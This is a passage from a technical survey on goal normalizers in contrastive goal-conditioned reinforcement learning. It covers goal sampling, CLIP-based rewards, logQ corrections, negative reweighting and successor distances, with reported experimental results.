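$$w(g) = p(g)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0.$$

At $\alpha = -1$ the weight is $1/p(g)$, the exponential of the normalizer $-\log p(g)$. In the building where the hallway, side room and vault make up 90%, 9% and 1% of future states, this weighting selects each a third of the time. At $\alpha = -0.5$ the shares are 70%, 22% and 7%.

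If the agent reaches the goals it practises, the rare ones become more common in the buffer, so the next round starts from more even frequencies. Pong and colleagues prove that the goal distribution converges to uniform under certain conditions. One is that the states the agent ends up in are at least as varied as the goals it receives, a condition that fails if the policy ignores its goals. In practice, a learned model estimates $p(g)$, and a less extreme $\alpha$ limits the damage when that estimate is poor. With this method, a real robot learned to open a door from camera images in about five hours, without a hand-written reward.

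Choosing rare goals would gradually reduce the differences between normalizers for a contrastive critic trained on the resulting data. This can make scores more comparable, provided that the agent can reach those goals.

DISCERN, the method of Warde-Farley and colleagues, handles goal frequency differently. It draws goals uniformly from a buffer of past observations, which changes as the agent reaches new places. It doesn't favour rare entries when drawing from that buffer. The decoys come from the same buffer, and this has a useful consequence. Write $q(g)$ for the frequency of $g$ in the goal buffer and $s_T$ for the final state of an episode. By Bayes' rule,

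$$\frac{p(g \mid s_T)}{q(g)} = \frac{p(s_T \mid g)}{p(s_T)}.$$

The denominator $p(s_T)$ is the same for every candidate goal, so the classifier only has to learn how likely an agent pursuing $g$ is to end up in $s_T$. If $g$ rises from 1% to 20% of the goal buffer, it is commanded 20 times as often and also used as a decoy 20 times as often, and the two changes cancel. Mastering a goal then raises its score relative to other goals, unlike in the platform example.

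This holds only when the goals are commanded and the classifier can represent the ratio. DISCERN also relabels some episodes, using a state from near the end of the episode as the goal. The positives in those episodes depend on which states the agent visits, but the decoys still come from the goal buffer. Any difference between how often the agent visits a state and how often that state appears in the buffer therefore affects the score again.

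### Rare because it is nearly unreachable

A state can be rare because the agent has neglected it or because almost nothing the agent does will lead there. Practice helps only in the first case. Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues tested this difference in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2022), using a grid world with 52 states. Four of the states formed a second room, which the agent could enter only from its starting square, with a probability of 0.001 per attempt.

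The experiment compared three ways of choosing goals over 1,000 episodes of 50 steps each. The first chose goals uniformly. The second, meant as a simple counterpart of Skew-Fit, weighted each state by one divided by its number of visits, counting unvisited states as 0.1 visits. The third, AdaGoal, estimates the distance to each goal and how uncertain that estimate is, then picks the goal with the most uncertain estimate among those that appear to be within a set distance, here 40 steps.

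AdaGoal learned to ignore the second room and practised on the most distant squares of the first, while the other two kept choosing goals in the second room. The rarity rule can give that room far too much weight. If the agent had visited the other 47 possible goals 350 times each and had never visited the second room, more than 99% of its goals would be in that room. Even after ten visits to each of the room's four states, the share would be about 75%, compared with 8% under uniform selection.

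This is a reasonable warning about using rarity as a guide, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to Skew-Fit. Skew-Fit resamples states the agent has already visited, so it wouldn't choose the second room until the agent had entered it by chance. The experiment also recorded only which goals each rule chose, not how well the resulting policies performed. Still, the theory also supports the warning. AdaGoal's guarantee depends on the chosen distance limit, while the number of steps the rarity rule needs may grow with the distance to the hardest state to reach in the world.

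A contrastive score couldn't replace AdaGoal's distance estimate, because it also depends on how common each goal is.

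## Image-text similarity as a reward for goals stated in words

A user can also write a goal as a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and use a pretrained model to score how well each camera image matches it. The usual choice is CLIP, a 2021 model with one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs, using the symmetric loss and the rest of each batch as negatives. The image serves as the anchor and the caption as the goal.

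### The frequency of a caption

CLIP multiplies the cosine of the two embeddings by a learned scale $a$, the inverse of the temperature. For an image $x$ and a caption $l$, the symmetric-loss optimum is then

$$a\cos(x,l) = \log p(l \mid x) - \log p(l) + C.$$

Here $p(l \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ has caption $l$. It involves no future states, so the score measures how well the current image matches the text. Engineers therefore use the score as a reward and rely on a reinforcement learning algorithm for planning.

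The normalizer is $-\log p(l)$, and the user usually has no way to look it up. Most captions are nearly unique, so the normalizer depends on how often similar captions appeared in the training data. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scale in such models is close to 100. If two captions have the same $p(l \mid x)$ for an image and one is ten times as common, the more common caption's cosine should be lower by $\log(10)/100$, or 0.023.

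The reward for success also varies with the wording. The average log-ratio over all images that match a caption is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the caption narrows down the possible images. Uchiyama and colleagues estimated it for captions from a public dataset. A caption about a green street sign reading "bodacious drive" scored 8.52, while several versions of "There is no image here" (left by annotators whose picture had failed to load) scored about 1.8. With 5,000 images, the estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of 5,000, which is 8.52, so the true gap may be larger. A gap of 6.7 corresponds to 0.067 in cosine. The raw cosines may differ by less, because the estimate first normalises each caption's scores over the images.

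### Why the log-ratio is only approximate

The cosine's narrow range is a minor problem for CLIP, because CLIP multiplies the cosine by 100. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) notes that cosines tend to work better than unbounded inner products anyway, and takes this as strong evidence that good embeddings don't require accurate log-ratios.

The embedding dimension is a tighter limit. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* shows that the scores from $d$-dimensional embeddings, plus a constant, form a matrix of rank at most $d+1$. The matrix of true log-ratios for millions of distinct images and captions could have a much higher rank, in which case some scores must be wrong.

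The low temperature also weakens the pressure to get the scores exactly right. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) analyses the limit of very low temperatures. In that limit, when a wrong caption outscores the right one, the loss is roughly the gap in cosine divided by the temperature. When the right caption leads its closest rival by only 0.05, a scale of 100 (a temperature of 0.01) gives it odds of 148 to 1, so training gains little by adjusting the lead further. Some newer training methods also no longer use a single conversion rate between cosines and log-ratios. *TeMo* (2026), for example, makes the temperature depend on how similar each pair is.

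Finally, the formula describes the images CLIP was trained on, and a simulator may look nothing like them. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) describes using a CLIP reward to train a simulated humanoid to kneel. The humanoid succeeded in 36% of trials with the simulator's original graphics, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% with both those textures and a better camera angle. The prompt was the same each time, so its frequency can't explain the difference.

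### Scoring a prompt against other prompts

MineCLIP, a model trained on 640,000 pairs of Minecraft video and text, came with an early answer to the problem of incomparable prompts. *MineDojo* (2022) turns its similarities into a probability $P_G$ with a softmax over the goal prompt and several others. For "shear a sheep", the others might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". With $N$ prompts in total, the reward is

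$$r = \max\left(P_G - \frac{1}{N},\, 0\right).$$

The subtracted term is the probability of picking the right prompt by chance. At the contrastive optimum, Bayes' rule gives the softmax a clear meaning:

$$P_G = \frac{p(G \mid x)/p(G)}{\sum_l p(l \mid x)/p(l)} = \frac{p(x \mid G)}{\sum_l p(x \mid l)}.$$

This is the probability that the goal prompt is the right description if all $N$ prompts were equally likely beforehand. Without the normalizer, the softmax would favour prompts that are common in the training data. A video that fits every prompt equally well gets a probability of exactly $1/N$, which justifies subtracting $1/N$. Any offset that depends only on the video cancels in the softmax.

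The reward still depends on which prompts are on the list. Suppose a video is seven times as likely under the goal prompt as under each of the others. With three other prompts, $P_G$ is 0.70 and the reward is 0.45. With 31, the number in *RL-GPT* (2024), $P_G$ falls to 0.18 and the reward to 0.15. If the list included a near-synonym of the goal prompt, $P_G$ could not rise much above a half, which matters when the reward depends on a fixed threshold. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) gives a reward of 1 whenever the softmax probability exceeds a threshold, so an agent might never earn the reward for a goal with a close paraphrase in the task set.

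*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) uses a design that takes less compute. It subtracts 21 from the raw MineCLIP score for every prompt and sets negative results to zero. Any single threshold like this is stricter for common captions.

*MineDojo* reports that, even with the softmax, a Minecraft agent rewarded with the raw probability $P_G$ could learn to stare at an animal without approaching it. The paper's alternative reward is the change in $P_G$ from one step to the next, which gives no reward for standing still.

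### Subtracting a baseline prompt

Rocamonde and colleagues used a single comparison prompt that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the unit-length embeddings of the image, the goal prompt and the baseline prompt, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. Their reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\rVert^2.$$

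At $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain cosine. At $\alpha = 1$ it depends only on how far along the line from $\mathbf{b}$ to $\mathbf{g}$ the image falls. Working out the projection gives that position as

$$t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbf{s}^{\top}\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}^{\top}\mathbf{b}}{2\,(1-\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{g})}.$$

The numerator is the difference between the two cosines. Any image-specific offset cancels, so a frame that scores well with every prompt gets no advantage. The two captions' normalizers don't cancel, and they shift $t$ by the same amount for every image. This leaves the ranking of images unchanged as long as $t$ stays below 1, but it makes the reward's size depend on the captions' wording.

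The humanoid learned five of eight poses with 100% success, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It succeeded at "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. All these runs used plain cosine similarity as the reward. Each agent had one fixed prompt, so the normalizer could not affect which images scored best.

The researchers tested the baseline prompt on the humanoid only for kneeling, where it brought the rewards closer to human labels. The improvement probably comes from removing image differences unrelated to kneeling. It can't come from removing a normalizer, because the researchers measured closeness with a distance based on the Pearson correlation, which ignores any constant added to the rewards.

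Later designs still use a contrast but handle the constants differently. *VLM-RL* (2024) trains a simulated car with half the cosine for "the road is clear with no car accidents" minus half the cosine for a prompt about a collision. It clips the result to between −0.03 and 0, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the top speed to get the car's target speed. A caption's frequency could therefore change how the car drives. If a rewording of the safe prompt were ten times rarer but fitted the images equally well, its cosine would rise by 0.023 and the reward by 0.0115. Without clipping, the target speed would rise by 38% of the top speed. An engineer who changes the prompts therefore has to choose new clipping bounds.

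*CURVE* (2025), which trains an agent to improve photographs, rewards progress instead. Its reward is 200 times each step's reduction in a softmax loss that compares "a good photo of" the object with a fixed bad-photo prompt. The softmax uses unscaled cosines, which differ only slightly, so when the good prompt's cosine rises relative to the bad prompt's, the loss falls by about half as much. The reward is thus about 100 times that relative rise, which at CLIP's usual scale is the change in the log-ratio between the prompts, and both normalizers almost completely cancel.

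*Reward-Zero* (2026) likewise uses CLIP similarity as a potential, so the agent's reward is the change in similarity. The signal was noisier for fine manipulation, where the relevant objects are small or partly hidden. *Preference VLM* (2025) also calls the plain cosine too coarse for such tasks and fine-tunes the model with human feedback. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) has a vision-language model choose the better of two states, trains a reward model on these choices and uses its output as the potential. Comparing two states for the same task avoids caption frequencies. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) still gives the plain cosine as the usual definition of this kind of reward.

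### Dividing out a caption's prior

Models that write captions have the opposite bias. They estimate $p(l \mid x)$ directly, so common captions score high. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, correct this by dividing by a power of the caption's prior probability:

$$\frac{p(l \mid x)}{p(l)^{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the logarithm of this ratio is the PMI, the starting point for CLIP's optimum. $p(l)$ can be estimated by giving the model one to three images of random noise and recording the probability it assigns to the caption. This works about as well as averaging over thousands of real images.

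Their results show how much a caption's prior matters in each kind of comparison. They took BLIP, a model that can both write captions and judge whether a caption matches an image, and measured how often its top-ranked answer was right:

| Task | Caption probability | Divided by the prior | BLIP's matching judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the caption for an image, COCO | 19.7% | 46.2% | 71.9% |
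| Choose the caption for an image, Flickr30K | 34.6% | 58.7% | 88.8% |
| Choose the image for a caption, COCO | 55.6% | Same ranking | 54.8% |
| Choose the image for a caption, Flickr30K | 76.8% | Same ranking | 77.8% |

When the caption is fixed, its prior cancels, and the uncorrected probability does as well as the matching judgement. The same probability does very badly when the model has to choose between captions, and dividing by the prior recovers about half of the loss. An agent with one fixed instruction faces the fixed-caption case, shown in the bottom two rows.

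Dividing by the full prior usually overcorrected. The best $\alpha$ was 0.82 on COCO and 0.72 on Flickr30K, which raised the scores to 48.0% and 63.6%. Lin and colleagues warn that full PMI inflates the scores of rare texts, as linguists had complained it did for rare words. On a test whose wrong captions were scrambled sentences, dividing by the prior cut accuracy from 99.5% to 44.5%, because the prior alone was enough to distinguish the scrambled captions from the correct ones. The right correction therefore depends on which captions the system must choose between.

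For CLIP, the equivalent correction would add part of $\log p(l)$ back to the scaled cosine. *Weighted Point Set Embedding* does this in theory by adding the log-probability of each class's captions when it converts ideal similarities into class probabilities. We can't estimate $\log p(l)$ from CLIP's scores, because the ratio $p(l \mid x)/p(l)$ averages 1 over images however common the caption is. Estimating it would require a separate model of the captions.

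### Captions and images that match too much

CLIP's image and text embeddings form separate clusters, and a common fix moves the clusters towards each other along the vector between their averages. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama et al., 2026) studies how some captions come to match far more images than they should when this fix is applied. Before the embeddings are rescaled to unit length, the move adds two terms to each image-caption score, one that depends only on the image and one that depends only on the caption.

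The caption's term acts as a goal offset. With a strong correction, it predicted which captions would attract too many images, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 across ten datasets. Captions with larger offsets were also wrongly assigned more images that CLIP had previously classified correctly, with a correlation of 0.78. This shows that such offsets can distort the choice between captions, but these ones came from the correction, not from caption frequencies.

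When a reward uses a fixed prompt, the image's term is the more dangerous one, because an image that scores high with every caption would attract the agent whatever its instructions. Such images exist. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counted how often each image appeared among the 15 best matches for a caption, and found that a few images, called hubs, appeared repeatedly while many almost never did.

*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) evens out the scores using a bank of sample captions. On Flickr30K, this raised the share of captions whose top-ranked image was correct from 74.2% to 79.2% when the bank held the test captions. With validation captions, the share fell slightly to 73.5%, and the best version with training data reached 76.0%. The correction works only if the bank resembles the captions users will write.

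### A penalty on instructions that pay too often

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, put a frequency into the reward itself. Their agents follow a list of written instructions in three games, and a fine-tuned image-text model judges whether the recent trajectory $\tau$ fulfils instruction $l$. The model made many false positives. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it even rewarded the agent for falling off cliffs. Their reward, BiMI, is

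$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q] - p(l),\, 0\big).$$

The indicator is 1 when the similarity reaches a threshold $\hat q$, set using correct examples, and the agent can collect the reward only once per instruction. The penalty $p(l)$ is the share of time steps in the previous policy's episodes at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. An instruction classified as fulfilled 60% of the time gives a reward of 0.4, and one classified as fulfilled 1% of the time gives 0.99.

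The games' scores for one of the two reward models, with a novelty bonus for comparison, were:

| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-off binary reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Binary reward with penalty | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Novelty bonus alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Novelty bonus, binary reward and penalty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

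The penalty helped in two games and hurt in Crafter, and the pattern was the same with the second reward model. In Montezuma, the full combination clearly beat the novelty bonus alone. In Minigrid, the full combination and the novelty bonus alone performed similarly. In Crafter, the agent did far worse with any use of the image-text reward than with the novelty bonus alone.

This penalty addresses a different bias. The normalizer in CLIP depends on how often captions occur in the training data, while Huang and colleagues count how often their model signals that an instruction has been fulfilled during the agent's own play. Subtracting this frequency favours rarely fulfilled instructions, just as dividing by a base rate favours rare goals, so the penalty doesn't undo the normalizer. Because the count includes real successes, the reward for an instruction shrinks as the agent gets better at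 it. The frequency of captions can still affect BiMI through the threshold $\hat q$, which is the same for all instructions.

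## Ways to remove or control the goal normalizer

Engineers who train their own goal-reaching agent can control the goal normalizer more easily than users of CLIP, because they have the buffer and decide how to draw the negatives. They can correct the score after training, correct the loss, or change the negatives. Several of these remedies replace $-\log q(g)$ with another quantity that depends on the goal, so the choice depends on what the scores will be used for.

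### Adding the frequency back

The most direct remedy reverses the formula for the optimal score. With the binary loss and $k$ negatives for each positive,

$$\log p(g \mid s,a) = f^*(s,a,g) + \log q(g) + \log k.$$

*C-Learning* uses this formula with one negative per positive, and Eysenbach and colleagues tested the recovered densities in a continuous version of a grid world. For any anchor, the densities of all possible future states should sum to 1. Theirs did, while the values from Q-learning with relabelled goals consistently summed to less than 1. When both methods learned from the policy's own data, Q-learning's prediction error was more than three times as large.

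The total is a weak check on comparisons between goals, because it can still be 1 when the critic overestimates the density at the vault and underestimates it in the hallway. The prediction error is a better check because it measures the distance from the true density.

If the goals are countable, an engineer can estimate $q(g)$ by counting. Any error in the estimate carries over to the score, so overestimating a goal's frequency by a factor of three raises its score by 1.1. Continuous goals require a density model, and how well it works depends on the number of dimensions. The normalised density model that Eysenbach and colleagues used as a baseline in 2022 did best on ant umaze, a maze task whose goals are two coordinates, but struggled when the goals were camera images. On the two hardest image tasks, pushing a puck and moving an object between bins, no baseline made any progress, and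 the contrastive agent succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts.

Adding back $\log q(g)$ requires estimating only one density for the whole buffer, which is easier than predicting a different density for every anchor, as that baseline had to. But a density model of images is likely to be least reliable for rare images, which need the largest correction.

A trained critic may also learn only part of the normalizer, for example when a rare goal looks like a common one. Suppose it has learned only 70% of the normalizer for a goal with a frequency of 0.0001. The goal's score is then too high by 6.4 instead of 9.2. Adding $\log q(g)$ still subtracts the full 9.2, which leaves the score 2.8 too low.

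### Learning occupancy relative to a reference

Some comparisons don't need the density of the negatives at all, only samples from it. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, make this the basis of their method. They write the occupancy as a ratio $m$ times a reference distribution $\rho$, which is the distribution of states in the data:

$$p(g \mid s,a) = m(s,a,g)\,\rho(g).$$

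Their version measures discounted time, which is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. A binary critic's $e^f$ estimates the ratio $m$ when its negatives come from $\rho$, with one negative per positive. Seen this way, the goal normalizer is a choice of units. The score measures occupancy relative to $\rho$ and misleads only people who read it as an absolute probability.

The reference cancels when the user asks about a region instead of a single state. The probability that the sampled future state falls in a region $G$ is

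$$P(G \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \rho}\big[m(s,a,g)\,\mathbf{1}[g \in G]\big].$$

An engineer can estimate this by drawing states from the buffer, adding up $e^f$ for those in the region, and dividing by the total number of draws. In the robot example, the bin scored 3 and made up 0.1% of the negatives, while the shelf scored 1 and made up 2%. Among 10,000 draws, about 10 will show the block in the bin and 200 will show it on the shelf. The estimates are $10\,e^3/10{,}000$, or 2.0%, for the bin and $200\,e/10{,}000$, or 5.4%, for the shelf. These match the occupancies calculated earlier from known frequencies, and the shelf again ranks first.

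This method needs only a test for whether a stored state belongs to the region. For camera images, the test could be a classifier that recognises a block in the bin. The method doesn't help with regions the agent has hardly visited. Ten draws give an estimate with a typical error of about 30%, even if the critic is perfect.

The same trick also estimates averages over future states. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues used their classifier to predict the average future state of simulated walking robots. Its predictions stayed accurate over long horizons, while a model that predicts one step at a time accumulated large errors.

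Blier and colleagues also derive a way to learn the ratio from single transitions, without a classifier. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ and another state $g$ drawn at random from the data, the update to the network's parameters is proportional to

$$\gamma\,\partial_\theta m(s,s') + \partial_\theta m(s,g)\,\big[\gamma\,m(s',g) - m(s,g)\big].$$

The part with $m(s,s')$ raises the ratio for the state that actually came next. The rest moves the ratio for $g$ towards $\gamma$ times its value one step later. The update never evaluates $\rho$. It also avoids a problem with ordinary Q-learning in continuous environments, where an agent rewarded only for hitting an exact point never receives the reward.

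In the equivalent reward function, though, the reward for reaching a goal is still proportional to $1/\rho(g)$, so it is 90 times as large for the vault as for the hallway. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test how well a robot would perform with these estimates.

An engineer who treats $q$ as a reference can also keep it fixed. If training always draws its negatives from a set of goals saved early on, a platform that makes up 1% of that set keeps a normalizer of 4.6, however often the robot later climbs onto it. But states the robot first reaches later are missing from the saved set, so their scores would have no finite optimum. Mixing in some newer states fixes this but brings back a little of the drift.

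### Correcting the loss

Instead of repairing the score afterwards, an engineer can correct the forward loss as Ma and Collins corrected the binary one, by giving it $f - \log q(g)$ in place of $f$. The corrected quantity then converges to the usual optimum, $\log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q(g) + c(s,a)$, which leaves

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log p(g \mid s,a) + c(s,a).$$

The network no longer has to learn the normalizer, so it can't end up learning only part of it. The correction can also adjust as the buffer grows. From the spot beside the platform, where the occupancy was 0.5 throughout, the target stays at $\log 0.5$ plus the anchor offset, whether the platform makes up 1% or 20% of the buffer.

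The loss still needs an estimate of $q(g)$ for every goal in the batch, and the anchor offset remains. The log-sum-exp penalty fixes only that offset. Li and colleagues give an exact alternative, which subtracts the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over the negatives. They apply it to an ordinary critic, so their result still contains $-\log q(g)$. With the corrected loss, the same idea gives a complete log-probability:

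$$\log p(g \mid s,a) = f^*(s,a,g) - \log \mathbb{E}_{g' \sim q}\big[e^{f^*(s,a,g') - \log q(g')}\big].$$

The average equals the sum of $e^{f^*}$ over all goals, and because the occupancies add up to 1, that sum is $e^{c(s,a)}$.

Li and colleagues' formula seems to be the closest that goal-conditioned reinforcement learning has come to this remedy. The evidence for correcting the loss comes from recommender systems, where engineers call it the logQ correction. Khrylchenko and colleagues describe it as standard practice at companies such as Google and Pinterest. Their production system processes a stream of data with far too many items to count exactly, so it estimates item frequencies with a count-min sketch, a compact table of approximate counts. A robot with goals sorted into many small cells could estimate goal frequencies the same way.

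Khrylchenko and colleagues also argue that the usual correction has a flaw. It treats all the items in the denominator of the softmax as random draws from $q$, but the positive item is always there. They start from the gradient of a full softmax over the whole catalogue and separate out the positive. For a user $u$, a positive item $p$ and sampled negatives $d_i$, this leads to the loss

$$-w\,\log\frac{e^{f(u,p)}}{\sum_i e^{f(u,d_i)-\log q'(d_i)}}, \qquad w = 1-P(p \mid u).$$

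Here $q'$ is the negative distribution with the positive item removed. The positive no longer appears in the denominator, and each example gets a weight equal to the model's current probability of choosing a different item. An example that the model gets right with 95% probability gets a weight of 0.05.

The table gives the share of test items that appeared among the model's top recommendations. The tests on the public datasets, MovieLens-1M and Steam, used in-batch negatives. The production test, from a music streaming service, used a mix of in-batch and uniform negatives.

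| Correction | MovieLens, top 20 | Steam, top 20 | Music service, top 10 | Music service, top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 31.3% |
| Standard | 38.9% | 17.0% | 7.6% | 43.1% |
| Refined | 39.5% | 16.9% | 7.0% | 46.2% |

Ranking many items for one user corresponds to ranking many goals for one anchor. The recommender results are therefore good evidence that removing the frequency term can improve such rankings when the aim is to predict what will happen. The benefit ranged from almost nothing on MovieLens to a near doubling on Steam.

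The case for the refinement is weaker. It clearly helped with long lists on the music service but did worse than the standard correction on the top 10. The flaw it addresses is also narrower than it sounds, because the standard correction already has exactly the right optimum with any number of negatives if the network can represent any score. This follows from the same argument that gave the optimum of the forward loss. The refined loss becomes exact only as the number of negatives grows, so its advantage must come from how a limited network uses its capacity or from how training proceeds.

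Every version of the correction has to match how the negatives were sampled. In their public tests with half in-batch and half uniform negatives, Khrylchenko and colleagues corrected every item as if all the negatives had come from the batch. In theory, this brings back the frequency term, but now in favour of popular items. It would lower the score of an item 100 times rarer than the catalogue average by 3.9 and raise the score of one 100 times more common by 0.7.

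### Changing the negatives

An engineer who can't estimate $\log q(g)$ reliably can try to make it the same for every goal. Huang and colleagues show that the anchor's frequency cancels, so rebalancing the anchors won't equalize $\log q(g)$ as long as the positives and negatives keep their distributions.

Uniform negatives are an option if the goals can be listed, like the items in a shop's catalogue. On the Steam dataset, Khrylchenko and colleagues got 18.4% with uniform negatives and no correction, close to the 18.6% from a full softmax. This beat in-batch negatives with either correction. They warn that uniform negatives tend to be less informative, so training often needs many of them.

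Power smoothing, which makes $q(g)$ proportional to $p(g)^\beta$, is a compromise, but $\beta$ may have to be much smaller than Word2vec's 3/4 to change a ranking. The shelf had 2.7 times the bin's occupancy and 20 times its frequency. With replay negatives, the bin scores 2 higher than the shelf. At $\beta = 3/4$ it still scores 1.25 higher, and the shelf scores higher only when $\beta$ is below about a third.

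The two practical ways to change $q$ are to draw new negatives and to reweight those in the ordinary batch. Drawing new negatives means encoding extra goals, and some of those goals will appear only as negatives, which seems to have hurt training in the experiments of Ziarko and colleagues. Reweighting each negative by $q(g)/p(g)$ avoids both problems, but rare goals then get large weights, and a few of them can dominate the loss.

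The building with a hallway, a side room and a vault shows the cost. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would give an average of similar precision. For 255 in-batch negatives it works out as follows:

| $\beta$ | Vault's advantage over the hallway from the normalizer | Effective number of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (replay marginal) | 4.5 | 255 |
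| 3/4 | 3.4 | 237 |
| 1/2 | 2.2 | 155 |
| 0 (uniform) | 0 | 20 |

Mild smoothing loses almost none of the sample here, while full uniformity loses more than nine tenths of it. The loss would be far greater in a buffer where some goals are a million times rarer than others. The weights also depend on $p(g)$, so the engineer again needs an estimate of how common each goal is. Adding a small share of uniform draws to the batch needs no such estimate and still caps every normalizer, which may be enough if the concern is a few abnormal states with enormous scores.

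### Standardising the scores of each goal

One way to correct a trained critic is to score each goal from many reference anchors, subtract the goal's average score, and divide by the standard deviation of its scores. Subtracting the average removes any term that depends only on the goal, including the offset that the backward loss leaves undetermined. This does not require estimating $q(g)$.

What remains is not the log-occupancy, however. If the reference anchors come from the buffer, the centred score is

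$$\log p(g \mid s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{(s',a')}\big[\log p(g \mid s',a')\big].$$

With replay negatives, the original score compares the occupancy with its arithmetic mean over anchors, while the centred score uses the geometric mean. Centring therefore replaces one base rate with another, which makes little difference in the building example. Anchor A's scores for the hallway and side room stay at −0.02 and 0.11, and its score for the vault rises from 0.69 to 0.78. The vault still scores highest, although A seldom leads there.

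Dividing by the standard deviation makes things worse. The building has only two kinds of anchor, and A's standardised scores are −2, 2 and 2. The side room and the vault now score the same, even though A reaches the side room only 14% more often than B does and the vault 2.7 times as often. Averaging log-scores also has a practical problem when an anchor can't reach a goal. The optimal score is then minus infinity, so the average depends heavily on whatever very low number the network outputs instead.

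Another baseline is more useful. With replay negatives, $e^{f}$ should average 1 over the buffer's anchors for every goal. An engineer can force a critic to obey this by subtracting the logarithm of that average:

$$f(s,a,g) - \log \mathbb{E}_{(s',a')}\big[e^{f(s',a',g)}\big].$$

For a critic trained with the backward loss, the average equals $e^{c(g)}\,p(g)$. The free offset $c(g)$ cancels, leaving the PMI of anchor and goal. This puts the scores of different goals on a known scale, and adding $\log p(g)$ then gives the log-occupancy. Without this step, adding $\log p(g)$ to a backward critic's scores would be meaningless, because those scores still contain the unknown offset.

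None of these adjustments can help an agent choose between actions. Singh points out that a transformation that preserves the order of the scores can't change which candidate action scores highest, and standardising is such a transformation when the goal is fixed. All of the raw critic's errors in ranking actions would remain.

Singh also tested leaving the contrastive score unchanged and giving the critic a second output, with its own encoders, that learned values from predictions one step ahead. On the three mazes, this output's correlation with nearness to the goal was 0.59 to 0.79, far higher than the raw contrastive critic's. The contrastive output still picked the right goal with an AUC above 0.96. Results on HumanoidMaze were weaker when the two outputs shared encoders. Training a separate output to estimate how near a goal is may therefore work better than correcting a contrastive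 score.

### Subtracting the goal's score with itself

The goal's own state can also serve as the baseline. Myers and colleagues compare the score from an anchor with the score from the goal itself, and call the result the successor distance:

$$d(s,a,g) = f^*(g,a,g) - f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid g)}{p(g \mid s,a)}.$$

The negative distribution cancels exactly, so it does not need to be estimated. An offset that depended on the anchor would not cancel, because the two scores have different anchors. But Myers and colleagues train with the symmetric loss, which leaves only a constant offset.

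In place of $q(g)$, the formula now contains $p(g \mid g)$, which is high where the agent can easily stay at the goal or return to it. Myers and colleagues show what the division achieves. They count the present step as part of the future, and write $H$ for the number of steps until the agent first arrives at $g$. Then

$$p(g \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H}\big]\;p(g \mid g), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d(s,a,g) = -\log \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H}\big].$$

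The successor distance depends only on when the agent reaches the goal, not on whether it stays there. Suppose a robot can reach either of two goals with certainty in ten steps. One is a platform, where it stays, and the other is a point halfway down a slide, where it keeps sliding. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the occupancies are 0.90 and 0.009, a gap of 4.6 on the log scale, but both successor distances are 0.10. Treating the two goals as equal is right if the user wants the robot to pass through the goal, but wrong if the user wants it to stop there.

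Uncertainty also increases the distance. If the robot reaches the goal in ten steps half the time and otherwise never reaches it, the distance is 0.79, the same as if it always reached the goal in 79 steps.

### The triangle inequality and its limits

Unlike a contrastive score with its sign reversed, the successor distance is never negative, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The reason is that going to a waypoint $w$ first and then on to $g$ is one way of getting to $g$. The discounted chance of arriving by any route is at least as high as the chance of arriving through $w$, and taking logarithms gives

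$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g).$$

A planner can therefore search for shortest paths without the endless round trips that positive contrastive scores would cause. Adding up the distances along a path can still overestimate the total distance. In an example from the paper, state 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and both lead to state 4. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the distance from 1 to 4 is 0.02, but the two legs through state 2 add up to 0.71 because the agent passes through state 2 only half the time.

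Myers and colleagues use a quasimetric network to build the triangle inequality into the critic. Their one-step method trains this network together with a separate network for $c(g)$, which absorbs the goal normalizer and is discarded after training. Their two-step method first trains an ordinary inner-product critic, then trains a quasimetric network to match the differences between that critic's scores.

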